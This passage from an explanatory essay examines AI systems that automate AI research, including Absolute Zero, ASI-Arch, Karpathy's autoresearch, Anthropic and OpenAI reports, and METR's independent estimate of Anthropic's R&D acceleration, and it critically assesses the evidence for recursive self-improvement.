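- **The program.** Given a few pairs such as 4 and 11, or 5 and 13, write a program that fits them.

The software runs each proposed program to confirm that it works, is safe and gives the same answer every time. It then has the model attempt the exercise and checks the answer by running the program again. The model earns a reward for correct answers and for setting exercises that it solves sometimes but not always. This keeps the difficulty near the limit of the model's ability, much as POET did with its obstacle courses.

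The researchers tried this on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights that had already trained on large amounts of human text and code. The models' average scores on separate programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On exercises like the ones they had practised, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving. This suggests that the ceiling depends on the starting model, but three models and a short run are too little evidence to show where it lies for a large one.

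The "zero" in Absolute Zero's name refers only to the exercises, because the starting model, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, had learned from people. Otherwise the two systems are similar. A better model sets better exercises, just as a better Go network played better games, but people wrote the training rule, the three kinds of exercise and the reward, and these don't change. Absolute Zero is therefore at level 1, though its skill is much wider than Go. It partly fulfils Clune's wish for a program that generates its own environments, because the space of possible programs is practically unlimited, unlike POET's range of hills and tree stumps. It still can't check an exercise that has no computable answer.

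### The "AlphaGo moment"

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for neural-network designs. The paper appeared online in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, but its current title drops the comparison to AlphaGo. Xu and colleagues present ASI-Arch as a break with Zoph and Le's kind of search, which they call "a selection algorithm rather than a creative agent".

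The team studied linear attention. A standard transformer compares every word of a text with every other word, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, so the work only doubles. The team started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by people.

In each round, a language model reads summaries of earlier designs and relevant passages from notes on about 100 research papers. It then proposes a new design, explains it and writes the code. Other software rejects proposals that are too similar to old ones, trains the rest, repairs faulty code and records apparent lessons from the results. The system chooses which designs to build on using a score that gives equal weight to improvement in training error, improvement on benchmarks and a language model's rating.

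ASI-Arch trained 1,773 small networks this way, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained the best five with 1.3 billion weights each. The gains over DeltaNet below are in percentage points, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Design | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, designed by people | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
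| Mamba2, designed by people | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| ASI-Arch, best design | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| ASI-Arch, average of five | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the best design gained nearly three times as much as Mamba2. Most of that gain came on tests the search had used to choose among designs. This may be overfitting, or the new tests may just be harder to improve on, since Mamba2 shows the same pattern even though no search selected it on the earlier tests. Four of the five designs gained something on the new tests, while Mamba2 didn't.

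A bigger difficulty is that the differences are small. Gated DeltaNet scores 0.58 points below the design it was meant to improve, and a single test of yes-or-no questions accounts for about 0.47 of that. If one test can move the average by half a point, a lead of 0.63 over Mamba2 is not very reliable, and a ratio of two small gains is even less so. The earlier studies of architecture search are also a reason to want a simple baseline. Three quarters of all proposals beat DeltaNet, which could mean that the language model is an excellent designer or that DeltaNet is easy to beat at that size.

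The comparison with AlphaGo is doubtful for other reasons. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each design idea came from, and it attributed 51.7% of them to the store of human papers. Among the 105 best designs, the share was 48.6%. This makes ASI-Arch more like the AlphaGo that studied human games than like AlphaGo Zero. Its gain was also small, about one percentage point in one family of designs.

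The number of good designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. The paper offers this as evidence that more computing power reliably brings more discoveries. It does, but we would also expect a straight line if the discoveries didn't improve the search. The designs never replaced the language model that proposed them. When the team repeated the experiment, it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another company's model, which used nothing from the first search. ASI-Arch is at level 2, like Google's controller, although it has a far wider range of options.

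Its successors have widened the search again or needed fewer trials. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar method to preparing training data and designing training algorithms as well as architectures. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) reported a search that evaluated 63 candidates, compared with 12,800 in Zoph and Le's first search. Its best design adds a simpler memory to an existing one. The simpler memory learns first, and the original then learns only the remaining error. The researchers trained the design at 1.3 billion weights to confirm that its advantage held at a larger size. Changing the order in which two memories learn is a design idea that a search over filter sizes could not have produced.

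### Is autoresearch only AutoML?

The old comparison came back in March 2026, this time as a criticism, after Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch. In it, a coding agent tries to improve a program that trains a language model. The agent may edit one file, but it can't change the code that loads the data, install new software or change the test, according to techntrek (2026). Each experiment takes about five minutes, so the agent can run roughly 12 an hour or 100 overnight, and it keeps changes that lower a single measure of prediction error. In one two-day run of about 700 experiments, it found some 20 improvements that together cut the training time for a larger model by 11%.

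Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, which *Fortune* (2026) describes as established practice at Google, Microsoft and other companies. Karpathy replied that methods such as neural architecture search were not nearly as powerful. *Fortune* itself distinguished an agent that can read research papers and form hypotheses from older systems that mostly rely on random variation or evolution.

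qiksolve reproduces a milder version of the argument from the discussion site Hacker News. Karpathy said there that he had considered calling the project "autotune". One reader asked what the project had done that a tuning program could not have done. Another suspected that without access to new papers, the agent might drift into adjusting settings, and had seen a similar agent try more varied methods when it could search the literature.

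Karpathy is right that the agent in autoresearch has more options than NASNet's controller had. It can edit the whole training program, so it could easily propose a new training method such as ScheduledDropPath, which the controller could not. But the critics are right that a fixed improver is working on a separate product, and that a test people wrote decides what to keep. The small models that autoresearch trains don't edit code. The agent's changes also vary from run to run, and an overnight run that only changes the size of the weight updates is tuning settings.

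The loop would close if a laboratory used the improvements to train the agent's successor. This is unlikely for a hobby project, but it is an ordinary engineering decision for a company that builds the agents.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic runs a test much like autoresearch on each new model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't carry over to real training runs.

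The same document says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code is only one part of a researcher's job, so this figure is not the share of research that AI does, though it is easily misread that way. Anthropic also concedes that counting lines rewards quantity. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which it calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median guess was that they got about four times as much done with AI as without it, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high.

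In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure closer to the question: how much of a company's AI research and development is performed by AI itself. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its own (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that were 26% of the working time and Claude did it instantly, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people lead.

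OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, a second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, examined where the agents are still unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main figures. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. The two posts are compatible, since an intern who works under direction can ask for help and the 46% excludes tasks where anyone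 gave it. But "research intern" suggests a more reliable worker than one who fails three-quarters of complex tasks in an important kind of programming.

Neither company says it has achieved recursive self-improvement. Anthropic defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and writes, "We are not there yet". OpenAI says a rapid version is not necessarily something it should pursue. Anthropic's definition is stricter than the one that counts a whole research operation, including its people. Both companies already use their models to help build the next ones, but under the wider definition it is still unclear how much the gains add to the capacity for further gains.

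### Measuring the speed-up from outside

The best independent evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to determine whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to and how much of the change is due to AI.

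For the first, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

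The second answer is closer to an informed guess. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That share of the extra 0.9 means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

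Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. An earlier discrepancy makes the redactions look worse. Anthropic's public risk report for August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

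"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore true of the estimate but misleading about how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes public evidence about automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

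If the doubling is real, it is by far the largest gain anyone has measured in a loop of this kind, but one measurement can't show whether r is above or below 1. A laboratory could double its speed once, reach each later milestone in half the time, and never speed up again. Finding out whether the feedback lasts requires comparing the multiplier across successive generations of models. If AI made research 1.3 times as fast with one generation, 1.7 times with the next and 2.3 times with the one after, the feedback would be holding its strength. If the third figure were 1.8, the feedback would be weakening.

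METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this and a simple extrapolation as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation assumes that the multiplier will keep rising, and the published figures cover too short a period to test that.

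### What people still do

At both companies, people decide what to work on. OpenAI says its staff set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says people are better than AI at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Across the six parts of a researcher's job, software now writes most of the code and runs most of the trials. It does a growing share of the work of interpreting them and deciding what to try next, but it seldom chooses the question.

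Anthropic's most ambitious published experiment gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weaker AI can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They devised every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the result fell short of the discovery the laboratory wanted.

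Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%. The selection favours the models, because every case was a known human mistake. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would have had the better idea about 42% of the time.

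Claude writes code at Anthropic faster than engineers can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company now also uses Claude to review each proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public website.
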